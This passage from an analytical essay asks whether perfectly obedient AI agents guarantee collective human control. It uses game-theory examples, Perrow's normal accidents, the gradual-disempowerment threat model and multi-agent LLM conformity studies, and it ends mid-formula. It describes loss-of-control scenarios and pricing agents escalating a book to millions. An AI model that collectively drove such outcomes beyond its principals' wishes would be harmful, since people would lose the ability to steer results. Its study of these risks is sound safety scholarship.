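# When individual control over AI agents adds up to collective human control

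## The inference from obedient AI to human control

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions on someone's behalf. It books, buys, negotiates or operates other software, where a plain chatbot only returns text. Many AI safety researchers try to build agents that do what the people in charge of them want. Suppose they succeed, for every system. It then seems to follow that people stay in control of the world in which those systems act. The reasoning fits into two lines:

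> Every AI system obeys its principal, and every principal is a human or an organisation that humans run. Therefore humans control what happens.

An *agent* acts on behalf of a *principal*, which can be a person or an organisation. Economists used these terms for human relationships long before AI, such as the one between a firm's manager and its shareholders. They usually worried about disloyal agents, such as a manager who looks after his own comfort at the shareholders' expense. AI researchers have a similar worry, and they use *intent alignment* to mean that an AI system tries to do what its principal wants. A system can try and fail, so the first line of the argument needs a little more than intent alignment. It needs *individual control*, which means that each principal's instructions determine what that principal's own agent does.

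Even if every AI agent is under individual control, it is a further claim that people collectively control the events that many agents produce together.

### Fourteen households and one washing machine

An imaginary apartment building has fourteen households that share one washing machine. The machine has two slots a day, or fourteen a week, and each household needs one wash a week. Each household has an AI assistant that books slots on a shared calendar. The calendar opens on Sunday night, and the assistants reach it in a random order. Nobody knows yet which evening will suit them, so every household sensibly tells its assistant to hold two slots, planning to use whichever turns out to be convenient.

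Every assistant does this. The first seven fill the calendar, so the other seven households cannot wash at all that week. Half the slots go unused because the spare bookings lapse too late for anyone else to take them. The next week the order changes and different households go without. No assistant disobeyed, misread an instruction or cheated, and no household wanted the machine to stand idle while laundry went unwashed.

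It would be unfair to blame the households for a careless instruction, as a numerical example shows. In the technical sense, a *game* is any situation in which each participant's result depends on the choices of several participants, and a *payoff* is a number for how good a result is for one of them. Suppose a wash is worth 4 to a household, and the freedom to choose between two slots is worth 2 more. A household then gets 6 with two slots, 4 with one, and 0 with none. The table gives one household's average payoff over all the orders in which the assistants might arrive.

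| | The other 13 hold one slot each | The other 13 hold two slots each |
|---|---|---|
| This household holds one | 4 | 2 |
| This household holds two | about 5.9 | 3 |

Asking for two slots beats asking for one in both columns, and also when some neighbours ask for one and others for two. In the right-hand column the calendar is full after seven assistants, so any household has an even chance of getting in. Asking for one slot is therefore worth half of 4, or 2, on average, and asking for two is worth half of 6, or 3. In the left-hand column a household that asks for two slots gets both unless its assistant arrives last, which happens one time in fourteen. An assistant much cleverer than its household would also have asked for two.

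The result is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of actions in which no party can gain by changing only its own action. A household that goes back to one slot while its neighbours carry on as before drops from 3 to 2. Yet if all fourteen households held one slot, each would get 4. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. This equilibrium is not Pareto efficient, since every household could do better at once.

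The households are driven there by an *externality*, an effect of an action on someone who had no say in it and who neither pays nor receives anything for it. If one assistant takes a second slot in the week when everybody holds one, its household gains 2, but the neighbour whose assistant comes last loses a wash worth 4. The first assistant serves its own principal, so it ignores the neighbour's loss.

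A house rule of one slot per household would fix all this. The assistants would be just as obedient as before, which suggests that their obedience did not determine the outcome.

### The fallacy of composition

The *fallacy of composition* is the mistake of assuming, without justification, that what is true of the members is true of the whole. Richard Whately described it in his *Elements of Logic* in 1826 and thought no fallacy was more common. Finocchiaro (2014), in *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality*, distinguishes three senses of the term that writers tend to conflate. In the first, a word shifts in meaning from "each" to "all together". For example, a bus burns more petrol than a car, but it does not follow that all buses together burn more than all cars together. In the second, a property of the parts is attributed to the object, as when someone concludes that a machine is light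 because every part is light. The third concerns groups of people, and the standard example is the commons. One farmer benefits from grazing his cattle there, and the fallacy is to conclude that all the farmers will benefit if they all do the same.

The argument from obedient AI is open to the charge in more than one of these senses. "Humans control the AI systems" can mean that each system follows some human's instructions, which is the premise, or that humans as a body control what the systems do together, which is close to the conclusion. The washing machine example raises a separate problem, because the machine is a small commons.

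But many arguments from parts to whole are good. A chair whose parts are all wooden is wooden, though a chair whose parts are all cheap may still be expensive, for instance if Rietveld designed it. In *The fallacies of composition and division*, the argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst offer a two-part test for telling such cases apart.

One half of the question is whether the property is absolute or relative. We can in principle tell whether something is green by looking at it alone, but to tell whether it is small we have to compare it with a standard, which changes with the kind of thing. A plate that holds only small peas may hold a large quantity of them.

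The other half of the test is whether the property depends on structure, meaning how the parts fit together. Being green does not depend on structure, since green peas are a green collection whether they are in a tin or scattered on a plate. Being edible does, because a pile of edible ingredients is not yet an edible meal. So does being poisonous, since sodium and chlorine are both poisonous but their compound is table salt. Shape is also structural, as four triangles can form either a larger triangle or a rectangle, depending on how they are arranged. On this test, a property passes from parts to whole only if it is both absolute and independent of structure.

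If the same fourteen households keep the same perfectly obedient assistants but add the house rule, or thirteen more washing machines, the residents now get what they want. The households, the assistants and their obedience haven't changed, so control over what happens must depend on how they are arranged.

It arguably fails the first half too, because the standard for a single assistant is whether it booked as its household told it to, while the standard for the building is whether the use of the machine matches what the residents want. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst make the same point about football: the requirements for a world-class player differ from those for a world-class team, so eleven world-class players may not make a world-class team. One could dispute whether control is a relative property in their sense, but failing either half is enough to defeat the inference.

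In another of their examples, which is closer to politics, a cabinet may be irresolute although all its ministers are resolute, because they want different things. The example also bears on the second half of the premise, that every principal is a human being "or an organisation that human beings run", because an organisation is itself a structured whole. Even if human beings fill every post in a ministry or a firm, its decisions may not be ones that they, or anybody, would choose. So the argument makes the doubtful inference twice, first from people to their organisations and then from all the principals to the world.

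The problem is less serious than the word "fallacy" suggests. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst treat such arguments as having an unspoken premise that whatever is true of the parts is true of the whole. That premise is false as a general rule, and the conclusion does not follow without it, but the conclusion may still be true. For example, in a building with fourteen washing machines, fourteen obedient assistants do give the residents all the control they could want over their laundry.

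Finocchiaro adds two cautions. The test gives at best necessary conditions for a property to carry over, so passing it would not by itself prove that the property does. And an argument from parts to whole that fails as a deduction often still provides some evidence for its conclusion. That seems right for AI, since humans are surely more likely to have control in a world where every agent obeys somebody than in one where none does, other things being equal. But we cannot infer from the obedience how much more likely human control is.

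Perfectly loyal agents are not sufficient for a good collective result, and they do not always seem necessary either, because structure can also work in people's favour. One of Finocchiaro's historical cases is the sociologist Robert Michels, who argued that political parties turn into oligarchies whatever their democratic aims, and concluded that democratic societies must do so as well. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected that a democratic society lets its parts compete, while a party does not. Oligarchic parties that have to compete for votes may therefore leave the society democratic. Similarly, firms with rather disloyal managers may serve their customers tolerably well if the customers can go elsewhere.

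### How the question entered the debate about AI

People who thought about many systems at once brought arguments of this kind to AI safety. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published in March 2021, tells several stories in which humanity dies out as a result of AI and no single source of human or automated agency is the cause. "Agent-agnostic" processes are those that do not depend on which agents carry them out.

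The dispute widened in January 2025, when Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors published a paper on what they called gradual disempowerment. A version for the machine-learning conference ICML followed, titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden jump in capabilities or a coordinated betrayal by the machines. Kulveit and his co-authors claim that people would lose their influence without either if machines outcompeted them in almost every role, from paid work and decision-making to art and companionship. They argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed people's participation. They also state outright that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough to prevent this loss of influence.

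The two-line argument appeared almost immediately in the reactions, at least on one reading of them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interpreted the economist Tyler Cowen as assuming that all AI would be "owned and thus controlled by humans". The wording is Mowshowitz's, and Cowen might well put his view differently. Mowshowitz makes two different kinds of objection to the assumption.

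The first objection is that many owners will let their systems run on their own, since those who insist on directing everything will lose to those who don't. This does not always mean that the agents are outside anyone's control, because a system told only to make as much money as possible, and then given no further instructions, is still doing as its owner said. The other objection does not dispute the premise. Mowshowitz writes that people can lose control even if the AI systems are aligned, understand and obey their instructions, and neither revolt nor collude. If he is right, the first line of the argument can be true and the second false.

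Critics reply that aligning each system with its own principal would be enough to avoid the catastrophe, provided this takes few extra resources, because people with honest and capable advisers would see the trouble coming and act on it. In the laundry room, the assistants would propose the house rule, which is possible. The reply assumes that obedient agents would help build whatever structure is missing and that their principals would accept the help. It does not require the general premise that what is true of each agent is true of all of them. The two camps disagree mostly about how likely the agents are to help and the principals to accept.

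### What the inference needs in addition

Several weaker premises could replace the false one. They overlap, since a booking cannot harm a neighbour who has her own machine. A group can sometimes manage without one of them if it has a substitute, as the building would with its rule. But if all of the following premises held, the inference from obedient agents to human control would be hard to fault.

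1. Outcomes are separable, so that each part of what happens depends on one principal's agent alone.
2. Agents' actions have no side effects on other people, and the best instruction for one principal does not depend on what the other principals' agents do.
3. Everyone whom the outcome affects has an agent acting for them.
4. Each agent has a single principal, and never has to trade one person's instructions off against another's.
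5. Principals and their agents share the information that bears on the outcome, where in practice each may know only a corner of it.
6. What happens answers to the aims that people hold jointly, including aims that nobody can pursue alone.
7. Principals have enough time to notice that things are going wrong and to change their instructions before the result becomes permanent.

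## What control means for one person and for a group

All seven premises concern the step from what principals tell their agents to what then happens, and a little notation makes that step easier to discuss. Suppose there are n principals. Principal i gives an instruction, tᵢ, and her agent takes an action, aᵢ. If the agent is obedient, aᵢ = tᵢ. The outcome, o, depends on all the actions together and on everything that no agent decides, which goes under the single letter w:

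> o = g(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, w)

The function g describes how the world turns actions into results. It includes physics and the rules of a booking calendar or a market. In the laundry room, an instruction is "hold one slot" or "hold two", w is the random order in which the assistants reach the calendar, and the outcome is who gets to wash that week. The house rule would change g but not the assistants, because an assistant that asked for two slots would then get one.

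An instruction can be a whole plan, such as "book Tuesday, unless it looks like rain, in which case book Thursday". Real instructions also leave a good deal to the agent's judgement, which the equation aᵢ = tᵢ ignores. This simplification favours the argument from obedient AI, since it grants that each agent acts exactly as its principal instructs. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) also treat humans as principals and algorithmic systems as agents, but they doubt that people fully control such systems, and they list a loss of collective decision-making power among the expected harms. The question here is what happens to collective power if people do fully control their agents.

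Individual control settles every aᵢ, but it leaves g entirely open.

### Joint capacity and responsiveness

A group has *joint capacity* over a range of outcomes if, for each outcome in the range, some combination of instructions open to the group would bring it about. That is a fact about g. *Responsiveness* means that the outcome that occurs changes with what the group wants, through a process the group actually has. The process might be a vote, a contract, a habit, or just each member's private guess about what the others will do. Write p for what the members want and s for the process that turns their wants into instructions. Then

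> o = g(s(p), w)

and the outcome is responsive if o moves with p, in the direction the members want. (A thermostat with its wires crossed also responds to the temperature.) Collective control needs both properties. A group can easily have joint capacity without responsiveness, because s may never pick the combination of instructions that would give the members what they want.

### Which groups can force which outcomes

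*Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, a 1982 game theory paper by Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg, studies what groups of voters in a committee can achieve together. For every coalition, meaning any group of players, an *effectivity function* lists the sets of outcomes within which that coalition can keep the final result. It lists sets because a coalition can often rule something out without being able to choose what happens instead. For example, a resident with a veto over pets can keep dogs out of her building but can't ensure that one lives there.

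*Representation of effectivity functions in coalition proof Nash equilibrium* (Keiding and Peleg, 2002) distinguishes two strengths of this power. A coalition is *alpha-effective* for a set of outcomes if it has a joint plan that keeps the result in the set whatever everyone else does. It is *beta-effective* if, for each thing the others might do, it has a reply that keeps the result in the set. Roughly, an alpha-effective coalition can secure such a result even if it has to move first, while a beta-effective one may need to see what the others do before it acts.

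The difference shows up in Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. A player who sees the other's coin first can always produce a match, so each player is beta-effective for a match, but neither is alpha-effective for one. *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) uses this game to illustrate *full inability*, in which a player alone can force neither a match nor a mismatch. The two players together have *full control*, since they can force either. One-sided cases, like that of the resident with the veto, lie between these extremes.

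When two people play Matching Pennies through obedient AI agents, each fully controls which side her own agent shows, but neither person alone can ensure that the coins match or that they differ. Making the agents more obedient or more intelligent would not change this.

The distinction between moving first and waiting also applies to w. Suppose the residents want a summer party that is outdoors if the day is dry and indoors if it is wet. If they have to choose the place a week ahead, no choice guarantees this, but if they can wait to see the weather, they can guarantee it. Obedient agents help because a resident can tell her agent "the courtyard if it's dry, the cellar if not" instead of waiting herself. Delegating to agents that will see the weather can therefore enlarge what a group has the capacity to do.

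### What full obedience does guarantee

Part of the argument from obedient AI is sound. Suppose every actor who affects the outcome is an obedient agent of some principal, counting people who act for themselves as their own agents. Then all the principals together have joint capacity over every outcome that g can produce.

To prove this, take any circumstances w and any outcome x that can occur in them. Since x can occur, there is a combination of actions a₁, …, aₙ with g(a₁, …, aₙ, w) = x. Suppose each principal instructs her agent to take its action in this combination. The agents obey, so they take these actions, and x occurs.

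If one agent disobeys, or acts for nobody, the proof fails where the principals fill in the list, because they cannot set that agent's entry. That agent's action in effect becomes part of w, and the principals can force only what holds whatever the agent does. Keiding and Peleg make the result part of their definition of an effectivity function, rather than a theorem, by requiring that all the players together can force the outcome into any non-empty set.

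How much this guarantees depends on g. If no combination of actions would end a drought by Friday, no combination of instructions will either. The circumstances also matter, since instructions that produce x in one w may produce something else in another, and the principals may not know which w they are in. In the laundry room, not knowing w is harmless, because asking for one slot each works whatever order the assistants arrive in. So the households had joint capacity over the outcome they wanted even in the week when half of them could not wash.

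### Two bakers with obedient agents

The proof shows that a suitable list of instructions exists, but not that anyone has a reason to give her part of it. This difference can matter even when there are only two people.

Two bakers on the same street each have an AI agent that sets the shop's opening hours. Opening on Sunday brings a baker 2 from new customers. If the other baker stays closed, the open shop also takes 3 from him, because some of his regulars buy there on Sunday instead of from him on Saturday. Working on Sunday also burdens a baker with extra effort and lost family time. The table gives one baker's result when this burden is low and when it is high, counting a week with both shops closed on Sunday as 0.

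| | Sunday work costs 1 | Sunday work costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both open | 1 | −2 |
| Both stay closed | 0 | 0 |
| Only this baker opens | 4 | 1 |
| Only the other baker opens | −3 | −3 |

When Sunday work lowers each baker's payoff by 1, both would rather have two open shops than two closed ones. When it lowers each payoff by 4, say because both now have small children, they would rather both close. But whatever the other does, each baker gains by opening, by 4 in the left column and by 1 in the right. So both tell their agents to open, the agents obey, and the shops open every Sunday in both cases, even though the bakers' joint preference has reversed.

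Their joint capacity is complete. Each of the four outcomes has a pair of instructions that would produce it, exactly as the proof promises.

The outcome is still partly responsive to what the bakers want. If Sunday work cost 6, each baker would choose to close on her own. Both prefer two closed shops once the cost exceeds 2, but neither closes until it exceeds 5. The difference of 3 is the trade that an open shop takes from a closed one, which is the externality in this example. Responsiveness therefore comes in degrees, and here the externality determines how far the outcome lags behind what both bakers want.

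### Control as setting and getting goals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that many people write about losing control to AI but few define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. They call whatever sets the goals an *entity* and whatever the entity uses to achieve them a *system*. The two can overlap, as when a country uses much of its own population to put a man on the moon. An entity can be a person, a firm, or a group as loose as the community of research mathematicians.

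They think control has four aspects. An entity must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. A driver stuck in traffic on the way to the airport may still save her holiday by booking a later flight, but she will lose it if she refuses to change her plan.

The system then needs a working *control loop* of repeated sensing, deciding and intervening. Each step can fail on its own. For example, sensing fails when a bus company cuts routes based on data from its timetable app, because elderly passengers hardly appear in that data. Interventions can also come too late, a problem large enough to need separate treatment.

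The system must also have *requisite variety*, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's term for enough capacity to counter whatever disturbances arise in its environment. A heater that is adequate in an ordinary winter may not be adequate in a blizzard. An office that can answer any one request for information may be unable to answer a thousand on the same day. Chin and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic variety*, what a system could do, from *effective variety*, what it will do in practice. A powerful heater set never to run at full power has plenty of intrinsic variety but not enough effective variety.

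The remaining aspect is *goal alignment*. It can fail vertically, as when a delivery driver steals the parcels, or horizontally between parties of equal standing, as when one manager dismisses staff to cut costs while another hires staff to raise output. One of their examples is two booksellers on Amazon whose automatic pricing systems reacted to each other until the price of one book passed 23 million dollars. Neither seller can have wanted an unsaleable book, but each system was apparently following its owner's rule.

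These aspects map fairly well onto the model. Requisite variety is close to joint capacity, goal setting and the control loop together correspond to responsiveness, and individual control secures vertical alignment between a principal and her agent. Whether two obedient agents end up at cross-purposes depends on g, which is where the framework is least developed. We can accurately call the booksellers misaligned, but that does not help us predict when separately sensible rules will conflict. Chin and colleagues list game-theoretic situations among the extensions still to be made.

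They insist that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. The thieving driver controls his own day, while the company has lost control of its deliveries. A shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without directing each sheep. The laundry room is the reverse case, because every assistant is under control but the week's washing is not.

Chin and colleagues apply the four aspects at three scales. An individual runs the whole control loop alone, so there are no members whose aims could diverge. A coordinated group, such as a firm or a state, has members with goals of their own and must keep those goals roughly aligned. Humanity as a whole has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. Its goals emerge from billions of people and institutions through markets, culture and competing ideas. Chin and colleagues describe control at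 this scale as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine humanity's future. People can lose this control gradually, through many acts of delegation that are each reasonable locally.

This last step is difficult if we infer a group's goals from its behaviour, because the group will then hardly ever fail to achieve them. Chin and colleagues allow goals inferred in this way, even ones nobody has ever stated, though they admit that such attributions may be rather subjective. An observer who watched the bakers through the years when Sunday work cost 4 would conclude that their goal was to open on Sundays and that they achieved it very reliably. To find that something has gone wrong, we need evidence of what the bakers want besides their behaviour, and for humanity such evidence is scarce. The definition in terms of responsiveness needs this evidence just as much, since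 p appears in the formula.

### Hard cases

Suppose the residents all want a green stairwell and the landlord happens to paint it green without asking them. They get what they wanted but control nothing, because the stairwell would be green even if they had wanted blue. Chin and colleagues define control so that such cases don't count, just as nobody controls the sunrise and a lottery win shows no control over the draw. Luck is harder to recognise when people do act. When Sunday work costs 1, the bakers' own instructions produce the result that they prefer to two closed shops, which must feel like control to them. We can tell that it is luck only by comparing it with the other column of the table.

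A benevolent dictator finds out what her subjects want and provides it. The outcome depends on their wishes, but through her process rather than one of their own. Wang proves that if one party has full control over a matter, everyone else together has full inability over it, because otherwise the two sides could force contradictory results at the same time. So the subjects lack joint capacity even if they live well.

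The case is less clear if the dictator holds a weekly poll and always follows the result, because the answers then work much like instructions. The subjects have joint capacity if her willingness to listen is a fixed part of g, but if it belongs to w and may be gone next week, they can guarantee nothing. It seems right to put it in w unless the subjects can remove her. Chin and colleagues describe elections as limiting what a government can do while staying in power, since voters can dismiss it. An AI system that looked after people very well without taking instructions from them would be in the dictator's position.

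Next, suppose nine of the fourteen households could change any house rule at the annual meeting but have never attended. Whether they control the rules depends on why they stay at home. If they are content and would come as soon as a rule annoyed them, the rules depend on what they want, and they have control that they have not needed to use. If they would stay at home even then, because each assumes that the others won't come, they have only joint capacity. In the vocabulary of Chin and colleagues, they have ample intrinsic variety but no effective variety. The two majorities might behave identically for twenty years, so attendance records would not distinguish them, but their response to a really bad rule might.

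Finally, a group may be able to stop something but have no way of agreeing to do so. Two technicians in separate rooms each hold a key, and a machine stops only if both turn their keys in the same minute. Both want it to stop. Keiding and Peleg show that when all the players have the same favourite outcome, the choices that produce it are stable, because nobody can do better by switching. But neither technician turning a key is also a Nash equilibrium, since turning one key alone does nothing. A telephone line between the rooms would solve the problem. It would change only s, leaving the machine, the keys and the technicians' wishes as they are, whereas the house rule in the laundry room changed g.

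Communication can also let a group do more. *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions* (2025) describes two players with two actions each who want to avoid one of the four combinations and use the other three equally often. For example, two night guards might want to be unpredictable to burglars but never both be away. Each guard must then be away a third of the time. If they decide independently, they will both be away one night in nine, but they can avoid this by talking to each other.

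Talking does not help every group. The members of a deadlocked parliament can talk to each other, but Chin and colleagues still class the deadlock as an inability to set goals, sometimes in only one area of policy. One could object that such a parliament wants nothing as a body, so there is no wish for the outcome to respond to. The theory of voting shows how hard it is to say what a group wants when its members disagree, and the objection is plausible if each party wants its own bill and would rather have no law than a rival's. It is much less plausible if every party would prefer any of the bills to no bill, because then they all want to avoid the same result and have the votes to avoid it, but it happens anyway.

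## Separable outcomes and tight coupling

The inference from obedient agents to human control fails for the households, the bakers and the deadlocked parliament because what happens to one party depends on what the others do. Without that dependence, the inference is valid and can be proved in a few lines.

An outcome is *separable* if it splits into parts o₁, …, oₙ and each part depends on one principal's agent alone, apart from the circumstances w:

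> oᵢ = gᵢ(aᵢ, w)

Suppose also that each principal cares only about her own part. Her agent obeys, so aᵢ = tᵢ, and her part is gᵢ(tᵢ, w). She gives the instruction that leads to the part she likes best among those that gᵢ can produce, and no other agent can make her part better or worse. Since every principal gets her favorite available part, the outcome is Pareto efficient. The group has joint capacity because it can reach every combination of available parts. It also has responsiveness, because a principal who changes her mind changes her own part. The principals don't need to vote, bargain or know who the others are to get these results.

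She does have to know which instruction suits her, but an agent that can see w makes this easier, as in the summer party example. Her goals do not have to agree with anyone else's. Chin and colleagues require the goals of a system's parts to agree only where those parts overlap, and in a separable world no parts overlap.

Even then, nobody chooses the overall pattern. Parents name their own children, for example, and no one decides that a school class will contain five Emmas. This does no harm if the parents only wanted a name they liked the sound of. But the proof does not apply to a couple who wanted a rare name, because they cared what other parents chose.

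### Caring about other people's parts

Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) showed how easily such concerns cause problems. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, in a passage reproduced in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), describes Lewd's desire to corrupt Prude as stronger than his desire to enjoy being corrupted himself.

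Suppose each man decides whether he himself reads the book. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". Lewd would rather read it than leave it unread, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", and the Pareto principle ranks one outcome above another if everybody prefers it, so "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads". Every outcome therefore ranks below another. Sen proved that no rule for ranking outcomes can work for every possible set of preferences if it respects unanimous preferences and lets at least two people each decide one personal matter.

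An example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard shows that the problem in Sen's story doesn't depend on there being only one copy of the book. Alice loves blue and hates red, her neighbour Bob loves green and hates yellow, and they detest each other. Alice would put up with a red house if Bob had to live in a yellow one, and Bob would put up with yellow if Alice had to live in red. Each has an obedient agent that hires the painters, and each house depends on one agent alone. Alice's best order is blue whatever Bob does, and Bob's is green whatever Alice does. So Alice gets a blue house and Bob a green one, although both would have preferred Alice's to be red and Bob's yellow. The outcomes are separable, since each house can be painted independently, but the problem remains because each neighbour cares about the colour of both houses.

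Sen concluded that liberal values conflict with the Pareto principle, and he thought that liberty might ultimately depend on people respecting each other's personal choices. But people's concerns about each other are not all spiteful. Most of us want the neighbours' children to eat properly, and that wish has the same form as Alice's. So although Alice and Bob may seem to have lost nothing worth having, the same kind of loss could matter in other cases.

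Prude and Lewd could avoid the problem by signing a contract under which Prude alone reads the book, and obedient agents might draft it and check that he read the book. The problem also disappears if Prude decides before Lewd, since he can foresee that Lewd will read the book if he doesn't. Taking turns doesn't help Alice and Bob, because each has a best colour whatever the other does. Allowing for people who see the same events differently doesn't help either. According to the website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has extended Sen's theorem to such cases.

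Sen's proof uses only the order of people's preferences, but their strength matters as well. If her own colour is worth 5 to Alice and Bob's is worth 1, she will refuse to swap, and if Bob feels the same, blue and green is an efficient result. So the inference still holds when two neighbours care a little about each other's houses. But if Alice has ten neighbours and each of their colours is also worth 1 to her, she would accept a red house to have all ten painted in colours their owners hate.

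### Small effects and many agents

The same arithmetic applies to effects in the world. Suppose, for illustration, that a principal's own agent moves her outcome by 1 and every other agent moves it by 0.001. If 100 other agents push in the same direction, they move her outcome by 0.1, and she is still in control for practical purposes. If 10,000 do, they move it by 10, and her own instruction has little influence on the result, even though she would not notice the effect of any one of those agents.

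The combined effect of the other agents depends largely on whether they push the same way. Suppose the outcome is the value of her savings and the other agents trade shares. If each is equally likely to buy or sell, independently of the rest, most of their effects cancel, and the typical size of the net effect grows only with the square root of the number of agents. The last column of the table shows a case between independence and full agreement. It assumes a correlation of 0.1 between any two agents' choices, where 0 means the choices are unrelated and 1 means they always match.

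| Other agents | All push the same way | Each pushes at random | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 316 |

If each of N other agents has 0.001 times the principal's influence on an outcome, and their effects have a pairwise correlation of r, their typical combined effect is 0.001 × √(N + r × N(N − 1)) times hers. With no correlation, it takes a million agents to match her influence. With a correlation of only 0.1, ten thousand agents have about three times her influence. So an outcome can be nearly separable between any two principals but not at all separable in a large population whose agents behave somewhat alike.

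### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

The table adds effects up, but effects can also combine in unexpected ways. The sociologist Charles Perrow began to study such combinations after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His book *Normal Accidents* describes two properties of risky technologies. In a *tightly coupled* system, there is so little slack between the parts that a change in one quickly affects the others. A journey with twenty minutes between trains is more tightly coupled than one with a night in a hotel between them. In a system with *interactive complexity*, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or understand at once. Perrow argued that in systems with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented, which is why he called such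 accidents normal.

A system is tightly coupled, in Perrow's sense, when its parts depend on each other and there is little slack. If fourteen households share a laundry calendar, their dependence on each other is less dangerous when the calendar always keeps three slots free.

Perrow's accidents start with a failure, whereas here we suppose that no agent fails its principal. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that accidents can also happen when every component works but the components interact unsafely. They add that employees can all do their jobs reliably and still make an organisation unsafe if those jobs serve goals other than safety. Obedient agents are reliable in the same sense as these employees.

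Adding safeguards can make a system less safe. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Similarly, an AI agent that monitors other agents is one more thing for them to interact with. Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic, because he considered only adding backups as a way to make systems safer and overlooked making them simpler and more loosely coupled.

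### How delegation tightens the links

Delegation lets each person do much more in a day. Someone looking for a flat might write to five landlords, while her agent can write to five hundred. If each action has an effect of 0.001, a hundred people whose agents each act a hundred times put as much pressure on a principal as ten thousand people who each act once. Each flat-hunter gains by sending more letters, regardless of what the others do. When many of them do so, landlords stop reading the letters, and a flat-hunter who writes one careful letter gets no answer.

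Agents that deal directly with one another also pass effects on. Suppose two shops have pricing agents, and each responds to a change in the other's price with a change r times as large. If one price rises by 1, the total movement in both is 1 + r + r² + …, which comes to 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1. The total is 2 if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the prices never settle, and r was evidently above 1 for the two booksellers on Amazon. Human shopkeepers respond to each other's prices too, but a person will usually refuse to charge millions for a book. A principal who runs a team of agents may have the same problem within that team.

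Agents that never deal with each other may still rely on the same payment service, cloud provider or booking system. A rush for concert tickets can slow down both a baker's ordering agent and a dentist's appointment agent if the same service hosts them. This is interactive complexity in Perrow's sense, because neither owner knows that the connection exists. People shared infrastructure long before AI, but tasks they used to do by telephone or in their heads now run through it too.

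Many agents also share a *base model*, a general-purpose AI model that companies build their own products on. Two rival firms may then make the same mistake at the same time because their agents are nearly the same system underneath. Parents who ask the same model for an unusual baby name may all get the same one. In terms of the table, a shared model raises the correlation.

There is some evidence that even different models lean the same way. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured which side nine language models favoured on 100 pairs of opposed opinions, such as globalism and nationalism or cats and dogs. For most pairs of models, the leanings correlated positively across topics, and more strongly within a family of models than between providers. De Marzo and colleagues find this unsurprising because developers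 train all these models on overlapping texts with similar aims. Models with common leanings probably have common blind spots too, though sharing an opinion is not the same as sharing an error.

### Groups of agents that depart from their members

If agents influence each other, we may learn little about the group by testing one of them alone. Flint, Aiello and colleagues investigated this with a *naming game* in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025). At each step, two randomly chosen agents each propose one of two words, such as "her" or "his". Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent is told to earn as many points as it can. It has access to only its last five rounds and is not told that it belongs to a larger group. The researchers tested eleven pairs of words and four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and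 QwQ-32B), and all agents in a group used the same model.

Agents earn the same points whichever word they all use, so the choice ought not to matter. Groups still nearly always settled on one word. In the main comparison, which used groups of 24 agents and 1,000 runs for each combination of model and word pair, that word often differed from the one a single agent's leaning would suggest. Interaction could strengthen an agent's initial leaning, reverse it, or create one where there had been none. A lone Llama agent favours "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more lean towards "gay". With "her" and "his", agents of all four models behaved almost alike before interacting, but groups built on two of the models chose "her" and groups built on the other two chose "his".

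Flint and colleagues then varied the size of the group from 2 to about 10,000 and found that larger groups gave more predictable results. GPT-4o agents have no initial preference between "White" and "African", but as the groups grew, the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63 per cent to 72, then 98, then 100. An early run of luck can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group luck averages out and the outcome depends on how the model responds to its recent experience. The group size at which chance stopped mattering ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

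Testing a single agent is a poor guide here because an agent that remembers up to five rounds can be in 1,365 different states, one for each possible history. A test of a fresh agent covers only one of them.

Most of the runs were simulations. Flint and colleagues recorded each model's probability of choosing either word in every state, and sampled choices from those probabilities instead of querying the model each time. The simulated groups closely matched live ones in the three cases the researchers checked. Real agents choose among more than two words, though, and real populations mix different models, which might weaken the effect or just complicate it.

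De Marzo and colleagues offered their agents no points at all. They mostly used groups of 50 agents that ran on one model. At each step one agent, picked at random, sees the opinions of all the others and states its own. It has no memory. Let m be the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone supports B to 1 if everyone supports A. The probability that the agent chooses A then fits this curve quite well for almost all models and topics:

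> P(m) = ½ (tanh[β(m + h)] + 1)

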